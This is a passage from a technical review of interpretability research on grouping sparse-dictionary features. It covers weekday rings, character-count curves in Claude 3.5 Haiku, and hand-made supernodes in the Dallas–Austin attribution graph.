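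The main comparison used layer 7 of GPT-2. SASA had 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active at once. The ordinary dictionaries had the same totals, 24,576 directions and 120 active values. For each measure, the table compares SASA with the best result from the TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries.

| Measure | Best ordinary dictionary | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter tokens fully absorbed | 21.4% | 8.7% |
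| Mean absorption in ten concept families | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in identifying a family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy of predictions from written descriptions | 88.4% | 83.2% |
| Prediction quality preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |

The concept families included weekdays, months, colours and countries. Part of SASA's advantage on the second measure may come from scoring a whole group of six directions as one unit. The third measure is fairer in one respect, because a classifier could use either one SASA group or up to six ordinary features to identify, for example, which weekday a token named. But it could only use features that fired on at least half of the family's examples, which ruled out a feature that fires only on "Tuesday". An ordinary dictionary with a clean feature for each day therefore could not score higher by using those features. When the classifier could use 24 directions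 instead of six, the gap narrowed to 94.8% against 86.7%.

SASA's advantage on first letters depends on the setting. With 60 active values, BatchTopK had a slightly lower mean absorption rate (9.1%, against 10.7% for SASA), and TopK also did better than SASA in some tests with narrower or wider dictionaries. On Mistral 7B, mean absorption was 25.9% for SASA and 66.1% for a published dictionary. That dictionary was twice as wide, was trained on twice as much text and used 285 active values instead of 80, so the design is not the only possible cause of the difference.

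In Mistral, 77 ordinary features responded selectively to month names, and the 12 most important accounted for 28% of their combined activity. Only 8 SASA groups did so, and two of them accounted for 67% of the groups' combined activity. In the main group, the averages for the twelve months formed a complete ring in calendar order. A group can also cover several concepts, as in GPT-2, where one group responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. To understand what such a group represents, a person still has to work out what its coordinates mean, and the paper has no automatic method for this.

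The paper also tested whether the groups affect the model's output. Adding the month group's average direction to the activation of an unrelated noun raised the probability that Mistral would next produce a month name from 5.6% to 78.7%. Control directions of the same length raised it to 7.2% at most. This is good evidence that the group represents the category "month". The experiment doesn't test the ring, because averaging over the months removes the differences between them.

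### Whether the ring belongs to the model

A picture of a ring is weak evidence on its own, because any seven linearly independent vectors can be projected exactly onto the corners of a heptagon in any order, including alphabetical. A ring is more convincing if the method that finds it does not use the calendar order. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the shortest closed tour through the averages for the seven days, measured in the full activation space, visits them in calendar order. There are 360 possible tours, so this is unlikely to be chance.

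The order could still come from the statistics of text without the model using it. Gupta and colleagues cite work showing that correlations in the training data can produce circles, and that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle but do the calculation in another way. Changing an activation and observing the output therefore gives stronger evidence than a projection that the model uses the order. Engels and colleagues show experimentally that position on the ring affects the answer, at least in their weekday task.

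If the ring is continuous, the positions between two days should also mean something. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for this in Mistral, whose representation of "very early on Tuesday" lay slightly towards Monday and that of "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next, using days, temperatures and colours, and found that the probabilities of the corresponding words also changed gradually. But we would also expect a gradual change from mixing two separate directions in changing proportions.

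Gupta and colleagues tested this idea mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They drew a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days and moved activations along it in equal steps. At layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and switched quickly between days. At layer 28, it changed smoothly, but activations so close to the output translate almost directly into word probabilities. They also found seven regions at layer 2 where small changes had little effect on later layers. These regions extended inwards and outwards from the curve like spokes.

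The positions between days did not seem to represent the time of day. In sentences such as "It was 3 pm on Monday", 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the ring. Changing the time moved a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by a similar amount to the time. Gupta and colleagues also used prompts that ended just before a time, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. A step of the same size in a direction outside the ring made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

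As sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" became more evenly balanced between two days, activations moved towards the centre but stayed near one day's spoke, so they did not fill the gaps between spokes either. Gupta and colleagues also examined about 33,000 excerpts of ordinary web text that ended in the name of a day. The activations for each day were widely scattered, mostly because the context shifted all seven days together. After subtracting that shift, they found seven clusters with few activations between them.

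For weekdays, the evidence therefore favours seven separate states in a circular order over a continuous ring. A dictionary with one feature for each day would then match the model's own divisions, whereas one with 32 features spread evenly around the ring would describe positions that the model hardly ever uses. Grouping the seven features would still be useful, because their separate labels do not show that the days share a plane or that their order matters in calendar arithmetic. Seven directions lying exactly in one plane would break the condition that Peng and colleagues place on atoms.

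This conclusion has limits. Part of the sensitivity pattern comes from the model's scores for the names of the days, although a weaker version remained after Gupta and colleagues removed those scores. It is also unclear whether low sensitivity reliably identifies naturally occurring activations. Most importantly, Gupta and colleagues have not yet tested whether the space between observed values is also empty for concepts that can take many more values than the seven days of the week, such as colours, temperatures and character counts.

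## Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The number of characters since the last line break can take many more values than the day of the week. A language model needs this count to predict newlines in text with a fixed line width, such as emails, source code and court rulings, where a line breaks when the next word would not fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, predicts these newlines. They described the mechanism twice, first with a family of learned features and then with a few curves.

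The task is harder for a model than for a person because tokens don't show how many characters they contain. In the main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", but it would bring the line to 51 characters, so the correct prediction is a newline. If the text describes element 50 instead, "tin" brings the line to 46 characters and fits. The model has to infer the line width from earlier lines, subtract the current count, and compare the result with the length of a word it has not yet produced.

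Gurnee and colleagues also removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

### Ten features for the position in a line

The study began with an attribution graph for the aluminum prompt. The features came from a 10-million-entry crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that covers several layers at once. In the graph, features for the width of the previous line and for the position in the current line activate features for the distance to the end of the line. The distance features combine with features for the planned word "aluminum" to activate features that predict a newline.

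To find the other position features, the researchers averaged each feature's value at every character count and looked for features whose average varied strongly and smoothly with the count. They found ten such features in the early layers. One of the features active on "called" fires between about 35 and 55 characters. The ranges overlap, so most character counts activate two features, and the ranges are wider further along the line. The family is a tiling of the kind Bhalla and colleagues describe.

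This selection works only if someone already suspects that the features track the character count. Before Gurnee and colleagues tested them on the rewrapped prose, they had dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to newlines and that they could not tell apart by looking at examples. But without the features, they might not have found the mechanism at all. They had first looked for it with probes and by replacing activations, and made little progress because they didn't know that the model represents line width separately from character count, and only on newline tokens.

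### One curve in six dimensions

The researchers averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among the averages, which form a twisting curve that looks like a helix when plotted in the first three components. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, the averages followed nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions. Ten features can represent 150 counts because two or three are active at each count, and combining them in different proportions gives points between their directions.

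A linear probe can also predict the count from a single direction, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance it explains) of 0.985 after layer 1. The count could still lie on a curve, since position on a helix can also be predicted from its long axis. A line would be a poor way to store 150 values, because either neighbouring counts would be too close together to distinguish or the largest would need enormous activations. A curve can keep the counts apart using vectors of similar length.

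Packing the curve into few dimensions has a side effect that matters for grouping. Suppose the counts lay on a circle and each should be similar only to its closest neighbours. An exact solution needs about as many dimensions as there are counts, and the best approximation in fewer dimensions keeps only the largest terms of a Fourier series. With five dimensions and a very narrow range of neighbours, the cosine between two positions separated by an angle $\theta$ is

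$$\frac{1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta}{5}$$

This cosine falls from 1 to 0 at 72 degrees, reaches $-0.25$ at about 104 degrees and rises again to 0.2 at 180 degrees. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, and found it in the average activations, the probes and the decoder directions. Two count features can therefore have a negative cosine while two that are further apart have a positive one, so cosine is an even poorer guide to grouping here than for the weekdays.

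### Estimating the space left

Attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, compare the count with the width. A head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token. It gives the most weight to the tokens whose keys have the largest inner product with the query. In these heads, the query contains the current count, and the key of an earlier newline token contains the width of the line it ended.

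In the activations, the probe directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, and they match best when the two numbers are equal. After passing through the query and key matrices of what Gurnee and colleagues call a boundary head, the directions match best when the count is slightly below the width, with a cosine similarity of almost 1. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such structure.

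A simplified version in two dimensions shows why this works. Put count $i$ at angle $\omega i$ on a circle and width $k$ at angle $\omega k$, with $\omega$ small enough that all the values fit within one turn. If the head rotates the count by a further $\omega\varepsilon$, the inner product is

$$\cos\big(\omega(k - i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

The inner product depends only on the number of characters left, $k - i$, and is highest when that number is $\varepsilon$. The same head therefore works for any line width. If both numbers were represented along a straight line, the inner product would be proportional to $ik$, which grows with both numbers and does not peak at any particular distance.

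Haiku uses several boundary heads with different offsets, usually in sets of about three, because a single head's output can be similar at different distances. The first boundary head, for example, barely distinguishes 5 characters remaining from 17. Each head's output lies almost along a line, but the sum of the outputs forms a curve that separates the distances. Two dimensions capture 92% of the sum's variance.

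Several attention heads also compute the character count together. Each head in the first layer attends to the previous newline for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. This gives a rough token count, which the head's output converts to characters at about four per token, adjusting for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer together predict the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

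### Deciding whether the next word fits

Near the end of the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next token lie in almost perpendicular subspaces. When the model adds the two representations, a flat boundary can separate the combinations in which the next word fits on the line from those in which it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from average activations and tested it on real text. Its AUC was 0.91, meaning that 91% of the time, a random place where the line should break scored higher than a random place where it shouldn't. Some errors occur because Haiku predicts the wrong next word.

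The most influential feature in the aluminum graph corresponds to this step. It fires when the next word would exceed the line width, raising the probability of a newline and lowering that of "aluminum". Its two strongest inputs are a feature for saying "aluminum" and one that detects that the line is about to end. Other features suppress the newline when the next word barely fits.

### Changing the count inside the model

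Gurnee and colleagues tested the count subspace by deleting it from the activations of one early layer. This greatly increased the prediction loss when the next token was a newline and had little effect otherwise. They then changed the count directly in the aluminum prompt. If $\mu_c$ is the average activation at count $c$, they replaced the activation $a$ on the last token with

$$a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

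They made a matching change to the token before it and repeated both changes in three adjacent early layers. Changing only the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. The same kinds of test also succeeded on the two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining.

These results show that the model uses the subspaces and the positions of the counts within them. They don't show that the curve is continuous, because every replacement was the average for a real count, and 150 separate states would produce the same outcome. But gaps like those between the weekdays seem unlikely, because probes for the count had a typical error of five characters, so the activations for neighbouring counts probably overlap.

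Another test changed only the text. Some of the counting heads, which normally attend from one newline to the previous one, also attend to "@@", which marks positions in git diffs (listings of changes to code). Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length drew the heads' attention and disrupted the newline prediction, which had a probability of 0.79 before the change. The researchers tried 180 two-character strings in all. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the newline as the top prediction. The few that disrupted it strongly were mostly code symbols or delimiters. Strings that drew more of the heads' attention away from the previous newline tended to reduce the newline's probability more. This is only a correlation, but the researchers had predicted the effect of "@@" from the heads' behaviour on other text.

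### What the features and the curve each explain

The dictionary produced the features without labels for line breaks, and an attribution graph can use these features on any prompt. But understanding a computation through many small pieces takes extra effort, which Gurnee and colleagues call a complexity tax. If ten count features interact with ten width features in a boundary head, there are 100 pairwise weights to explain. With the curves, a single rotation explains the same comparison.

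The curves took much more manual work, and finding them required a quantity that the researchers could calculate for every token. This calculation is easy for character counts but much harder for most concepts. For steps that depend on meaning, such as choosing the word "aluminum", the study had only the features.

The ten features are redundant, but unlike near-duplicates, each carries information about a different part of the line, so merging them into one feature would erase the count. A useful group has to keep their separate values as coordinates on the curve. An attribution graph could show the group as one node, but that node would need a value, such as "42 characters", as well as a name.

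Wider dictionaries also didn't divide the character count into steadily finer ranges, which *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* had warned might happen. Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes and found features with very similar ranges in each. They suggest that the start of the line fixes where the ranges begin. The comparison is good evidence against ever-finer division here, although it covers only one quantity and three dictionaries.

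Features also overlap in other ways. Three features fire at character counts of about 20 to 45, one on lines of any width, another mainly on long lines and the third mainly near the end of a line. The last two could be composites of count and width, or the model itself could have features for these combinations. Features for token length also fail to fire on some common tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues suspect absorption is the cause.

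### Other models and other tasks

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same structure in open models. The largest GPT-2 model predicted 19.7% of newlines correctly, while the smaller Pythia-410M predicted 63.8%, so model size alone did not determine whether a model could do the task. In the stronger models, three principal components explained at least 93.9% of the variance among the average activations, and individual features again covered limited ranges of positions. Automatically generated feature labels often did not describe this role. However, T-Tech wrapped every text at 150 characters, so the character count and the remaining space always added up to about 150, and probing could not establish which of the two a model represented.

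The evidence is stronger for Llama 3.1 8B. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a helix-like curve there and showed that deleting its three main dimensions sharply increased line-break errors, while deleting three random dimensions did not. They then trained the model to bring its internal counts closer to an ideal helix, without training it on the correct output. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. But copying the improved helix alone into the original model only reduced the error to 12.9. Training on the helix must therefore have improved something else too, so the helix is only part of the mechanism.

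The comparison between two curves also occurs outside line-breaking. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences with a given number of words and found three attention heads that track how close the end is. The same heads compare position with length in base64 strings. When the researchers replaced the activations at the closing marks of two earlier strings with those from shorter strings, the model predicted that the next string would end at about the shorter length. In ordinary text, the heads were also strongly active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, though the researchers did not test whether the model relied on them in each of these cases.

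Comparing two numbers seems to make little use of such a curve. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5 7B which of two numbers was larger. The model's representations of the numbers lay on a curve, but changing an activation along a single direction was enough to change the answer. The model adds the two representations in a plane where a straight line separates the possible answers, much as Haiku does when it decides whether a word fits. Finding the larger number requires only this line, while a boundary head has to detect a particular distance. How best to group number features may therefore depend on which calculation a researcher wants to explain.

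## Hand-made groups in the Dallas–Austin circuit graph

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku assigns a probability of 98% to "Austin". It might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised a link between the two cities. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the middle step with an attribution graph. Such graphs often have hundreds of nodes even after researchers remove the unimportant ones, so Lindsey and colleagues sorted the main nodes by hand and drew a diagram with six groups: "Dallas", "state", "capital", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

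### Building the graph

The method, which comes from the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks of neurons that process each token separately. Like attention heads, MLPs add their output to the residual stream, a running total that passes from layer to layer. A sparse autoencoder could describe this total at every layer, but its features would influence those of later layers through the MLPs, which are nonlinear. A transcoder avoids this problem because it is a sparse dictionary trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, so its features can replace the neurons.

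Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. Let $f^{k}$ be the list of feature values at layer $k$, and let the columns of $D^{k \to \ell}$ be the directions that these features write at layer $\ell$. The reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$ is then

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} D^{k \to \ell} f^{k}$$

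All layers train together to minimize reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token.

Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model. For a smaller, 18-layer language model, the best replacement model matched the original's most likely next token on half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts that were easy for the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore explain a particular answer by building a local replacement model for its prompt. They fix the attention patterns and the factors that rescale activations at the original model's values on that prompt, and add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Because these corrections guarantee that the local replacement model gives exactly the original's output, the match doesn't show that the two models compute the answer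 in the same way.

The graph has four types of node: tokens in the prompt, active features, candidate output tokens, and error nodes for the parts that the transcoder missed. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret them. An edge from feature $s$ to node $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = f_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $f_s$ is the value of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes from what $s$ writes to what $t$ reads, including routes through attention heads. Because the nonlinear parts are fixed, a feature's total input is simply the sum of its incoming edges.

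Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. If $M$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other, over paths of any length, is

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots$$

For example, if a Dallas feature supplies half of a Texas feature's input, and the Texas feature supplies 40% of the input to "Austin", that path contributes $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one in 500 edges. The cut-off is arbitrary. For one prompt about an acronym, an 80% threshold left 55 nodes and a 95% threshold left 236.

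### Sorting the nodes by role

Ameisen and colleagues use the term "supernode" for a group of nodes that they treat as a unit. To decide what belongs in one, a researcher reads the texts on which each feature fires most strongly, checks which output tokens it directly promotes, and looks at its connections in the graph. The promoted tokens are most useful for features in late layers, because early features act mainly through other features.

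In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the "capital" group includes four features that fire most strongly on the exact word "capital". Another feature also fires later in questions about state capitals, and on a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong. A multilingual feature responds to phrases for "capital" in Turkish, Hindi, Indonesian and German. The "Texas" group contains features for various Texas-related contexts, none specific to Dallas or Austin.

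Other groups are based more on what a feature does than on when it fires. One feature fires on landmarks in central Texas but is in the "say Austin" group because it strongly promotes the token "Austin". The "say a capital" group includes a feature that promotes US state capitals and another that promotes national capitals, although the second fires most strongly on lists of US states and their capitals. A third member directly promotes seemingly unrelated tokens but often fires just before the name of a national capital.

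Ameisen and colleagues generally want the nodes in a group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering nodes automatically by decoder direction and by the edges of the graph, but neither produced all the groups they needed. (Later work automates more of this step.)

Once the groups exist, the edges between them need weights too. Let $S$ and $T$ be two groups, $A'_{ts}$ the normalised weight of the edge from node $s$ to node $t$, and $e_t$ the share of $t$'s input that comes from outside its own group. The weight of the edge from $S$ to $T$ is

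$$\frac{\sum_{t \in T} e_t \sum_{s \in S} A'_{ts}}{\sum_{t \in T} e_t}$$

Suppose "Texas" has two nodes. The first gets all its input from outside the group, half of it from "Dallas". The second gets 80% of its input from the first, 10% from "Dallas", and 10% from other nodes outside the group. The edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" is then $(1 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.1)/1.2 \approx 0.43$, whereas a plain average would be 0.30. The formula gives less weight to nodes that mainly repeat what others in their group supply.

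In the finished diagram, "Dallas" activates "Texas", with some help from "state", while "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both raise the probability of "Austin", directly and through "say Austin". An edge also runs straight from "Dallas" to "say Austin", so the graph contains a shortcut as well as the two-step route through "Texas".

### Why one concept needs several nodes

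One reason is feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that fired on all of them. According to *Circuit Tracing*, one feature in a dictionary of 300,000 features fired on six of the prompts, but in the dictionary of 30 million, almost half of the "during" features fired on only one prompt. Grouping features can therefore restore a general concept that the dictionary has split.

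Repetition across layers adds more nodes. In many models, the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a signal has to grow too for later layers to detect it. If each layer has its own transcoder, each transcoder can end up with a separate feature that amplifies the same concept. A feature that fires on two tokens also counts as two nodes.

Both kinds of repetition appear in a graph of the Dallas prompt for Gemma 2 2B that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) share in *circuit-tracer*. Its "Texas" group has six features from six layers, all at the token "Dallas". One of these features also fires at "is", but that node is not in the group. A node's role can thus depend on its position as well as its feature.

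Some nodes belong together only on a particular prompt. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features fire on "Digital", each for a different capitalisation or context of the word. The word's initial D is what matters for this completion, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. In another prompt, about Michael Jordan, Ameisen and colleagues included in a supernode a feature that fires more strongly on "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". These features aren't near-duplicates in general, so merging them in the dictionary because they share a supernode would be a mistake.

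### What a cross-layer transcoder removes

A cross-layer transcoder can replace a chain of amplifying features with one feature that writes to many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from per-layer transcoders contained a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph had only layer 1 features in their place. Ameisen and colleagues report that the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones, with 10 million features in each set.

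This makes a graph easier to read and lowers the risk that one missing feature will break a chain. But it can hide steps that the model takes. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and then features for the city and the country reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this. If the original model works as the per-layer graph shows, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it. Some of the repetition across layers is therefore real structure in the model, even where it looks like redundancy in a dictionary.

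A cross-layer transcoder also doesn't reduce feature splitting within a layer or combine features that share a role only on one prompt, so researchers still have to group nodes by hand.

### Changing whole groups inside Haiku

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. They fixed the labels and groups before measuring the results, so they couldn't regroup features to fit the outcome.

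In one set of tests, the researchers inhibited a whole group of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model's top answers became other state capitals, Albany and Sacramento. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "Texas". When the researchers inhibited "say a capital", the model named things other than capitals. The two routes in the diagram therefore seem to carry different information, one about the place and the other about the kind of answer.

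They then replaced the Texas features with those for other places. To find features for California, for example, they made a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". Back in the original prompt, they inhibited the Texas group and activated the California group. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results:

| Replacement for "Texas" | Strength of new features | New top answer | Probability |
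|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

These swaps are more convincing than inhibition alone, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from answering "Austin", but few would make it give the right capital for a chosen replacement. Although the prompt still contained "Dallas", the shortcut was too weak to preserve the original answer. The results also show that a group from one prompt can work in another. However, places that are not US states needed a much stronger intervention, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest the features for these places may fit less naturally into this circuit.

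The changes inside the model are weaker evidence for the graph than the changes in its answers. The experimenters calculate the altered MLP outputs once and hold them fixed up to a chosen layer, then let the rest of the model run. Up to that layer, the direct effect of one feature on another has to agree with the graph, because the graph and the experiment use the same weights. The method may therefore partly guarantee the fall in "Texas" after inhibiting "Dallas". Effects in later layers, and especially on the output, could have contradicted the graph, which is why Lindsey and colleagues regard the output as the most important test.

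### Open tools and the work involved

Other researchers can repeat the experiment with circuit-tracer, an open-source library that builds and prunes graphs and lets users group nodes and change features in models with up to 14 billion parameters. Hanna and colleagues used it on Gemma 2 2B with a cross-layer transcoder of 2.5 million features. They multiplied the Texas features by $-4$ and set the California features to 10 times their original values, in layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%. The change was much less complete than in Haiku, but it shows that the result doesn't depend on one company's private model. Lindsey and Ameisen also co-wrote this work, so it isn't a fully independent replication.

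The website Neuronpedia lets users apply the same method without programming, and they had made more than 7,000 graphs there by the time of its 2025 review of the field. The review describes separate implementations by the research groups EleutherAI and Goodfire. In Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the best cross-layer transcoder had 79 active features and a token accuracy of 59%, which Goodfire considers consistent with the original results.

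Making a graph is now much easier than interpreting one. According to *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the initial analysis of a graph takes hours of manual work, since a researcher may have to check a feature in dozens of contexts to find out what it represents. Hanna and colleagues likewise describe labelling and grouping as highly manual. The dictionary also has to be trained once, and Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI.

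Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published the successes. Grouping the visible nodes can't fix two of the problems behind the failures. In some cases, most of the relevant nodes were error nodes. In others, the important step was how the model computed which tokens to attend to, which the method holds fixed and doesn't explain.

### Objections to grouping by hand

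*Circuit Tracing* calls supernodes a "not-very-principled abstraction". Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how coherent their groups were, leaving readers to judge this from the features. Two researchers could therefore draw different diagrams from the same graph, and no published score would show which was better.

Mistaken labels can lead to mistaken groups. In a study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check every feature on all pairs of numbers below 100, and they found that they had mislabelled many features when using example texts alone. One feature that seemed to detect any sum ending in 5 actually detected a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. They expect such errors to be worse for vaguer concepts, such as reasons to refuse a request, and suspect that their broad labels group together features with different roles.

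Groups are also hard to compare across prompts. Because the "during" features are so specific, two graphs could each have a group called "say during" with no features in common. The shared name would make the mechanism look more general than the evidence shows. Neuronpedia describes these graphs as execution traces, which record how a model handled one input, rather than as general algorithms.

A group can also hide opposing effects among its members. Suppose two nodes in one group affect a later node with weights of $+0.3$ and $-0.3$. Adding the signed weights gives zero, so the diagram would show no connection. Adding the absolute values gives 0.6, a strong connection that doesn't show whether the group excites or inhibits the later node. The rule that members should have effects of the same sign guards against this, but a researcher has to apply it to every relevant target. Even a single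 feature can affect another through several paths with opposite signs.

Ameisen and colleagues answer the charge that the groups are merely convenient labels by arguing that a grouping leads to predictions, which interventions can test. If "Texas" were an arbitrary collection of features, replacing it with "California" should not reliably produce "Sacramento". This is a good reply, but the experiments usually change many features at once, and the researchers often try several layer ranges and use the one with the largest effect. They also check the direction of an effect more than its size.

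Effect sizes are hard to compare between groups. In the acronym example, the group for putting an A in the second position had one feature, while the group for starting with D had six. Reversing the sign of the A feature had only a minor effect on the answer, but multiplying it by $-5$ had a clear one. A weak effect can result from a small group or an indirect route to the output, so it does not show that the concept is unimportant.

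A successful swap also does not establish which features belong in a group. If two of the Texas features produced most of the effect, the others could be irrelevant and "Sacramento" might still appear. A researcher who left out a few weak features, or moved the feature for central Texas landmarks from "say Austin" to "Texas", might get the same answer and conclude that a different grouping was right. The swap does not show whether Haiku has a single Texas feature that the dictionary split or several that it uses together.

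Changing features one at a time gives finer evidence. Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, which suggests that individual connections are often informative, at least over short distances. In a separate test, the replacement model's response to a change matched the original model's fairly well one layer later, but the errors grew considerably in later layers.

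## Grouping graph nodes by their responses and causal roles

People grouped the features in the Dallas–Austin graph by reading example texts for each one. Three later methods replace much of that reading with measurements. Probe prompting compares how features respond when the prompt changes. ADAG compares nodes by the input tokens that drive them and the outputs they affect. Co-activation modules link features that fire together in neighbouring layers. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) instead uses a language model to sort features by their written descriptions.

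### Sorting features with probe prompts

*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* starts with an attribution graph for one prompt and keeps the features that most influence the answer. A language model then lists the concepts in the prompt and writes a few short probes that use them in other contexts. For "The company that makes the iPhone was founded by", the probes include "A famous product is the iPhone" and "The founder of Apple is Steve Jobs". The pipeline runs these probes through the model being studied and records how strongly each feature fires on every token.

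It condenses each feature's records into a few numbers. One is how often the strongest response falls on the same word. Another is how often that word is a function word, such as "is" or "of", instead of a content word, such as "Apple". A third is the sparsity ratio, which is the peak value minus the mean, divided by the peak. A feature that fires at 10 on one of ten tokens and at 0 on the rest has a ratio of 0.9. If it fires at 6 on the other nine, the ratio is 0.36.

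Fixed thresholds then assign each feature to one of four roles:

| Role | Main conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single word | Peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of probes | Fires only on "iPhone" |
| Concept | Peaks reliably on related content words, or is in an early layer | Fires on "Edward", "Hopper" and "Nighthawks" |
| Relationship | Median sparsity ratio below 0.45 | Fires throughout sentences about states and capitals |
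| Say X | Peaks on function words in at least half of the probes, with a consistency of at least 0.90, in layer 7 or later | Fires on "is" just before an answer |

A weighted score settles cases that fit several roles. Features that meet the conditions on fewer than 60% of the probes stay ungrouped.

Features with the same role and the same name form a group. The pipeline names a single-word or concept feature after the content word on which it fires most strongly. It names a "say" feature after the nearest content word, searching forward from words such as "is" and backward from words such as "of". The name "Say (Austin)" therefore records where a feature fires in the probes. The rules don't check whether the feature raises the probability of "Austin".

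Explicit rules let a researcher see why a feature ended up in a group and change the threshold responsible. The exact thresholds matter little, since moving any of the four main ones by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features. The number of roles is less certain, because when the researchers clustered about 8,000 features on the same measurements without the rules, three criteria gave 8, 10 and 13 as the best number of clusters. The rules also depend on the language. A French prompt about the opposite of "petit" produced no usable groups until the researchers added French function words.

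The paper compares these groups with two automatic clusterings of the same features, taken from a graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan. One is based on the cosine similarity between the features' activations, and the other on each feature's layer and influence.

| Measure | Probe prompting | Cosine | Layer and influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the peak token | 0.425 | 0.183 | 0.301 |
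| Similarity of firing patterns | 0.762 | 0.130 | 0.415 |
| Silhouette score | 0.124 | −0.386 | 0.707 |

The silhouette score compares a feature's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. Probe prompting does best on the first two measures, but part of its advantage is built in because its rules use quantities close to those measures. The cosine clustering was also a weak competitor, with a negative silhouette score, which means that features were typically closer to another cluster than to their own. It compared activations, so the result is only weak evidence about grouping by decoder direction.

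### Swapping labelled groups between prompts

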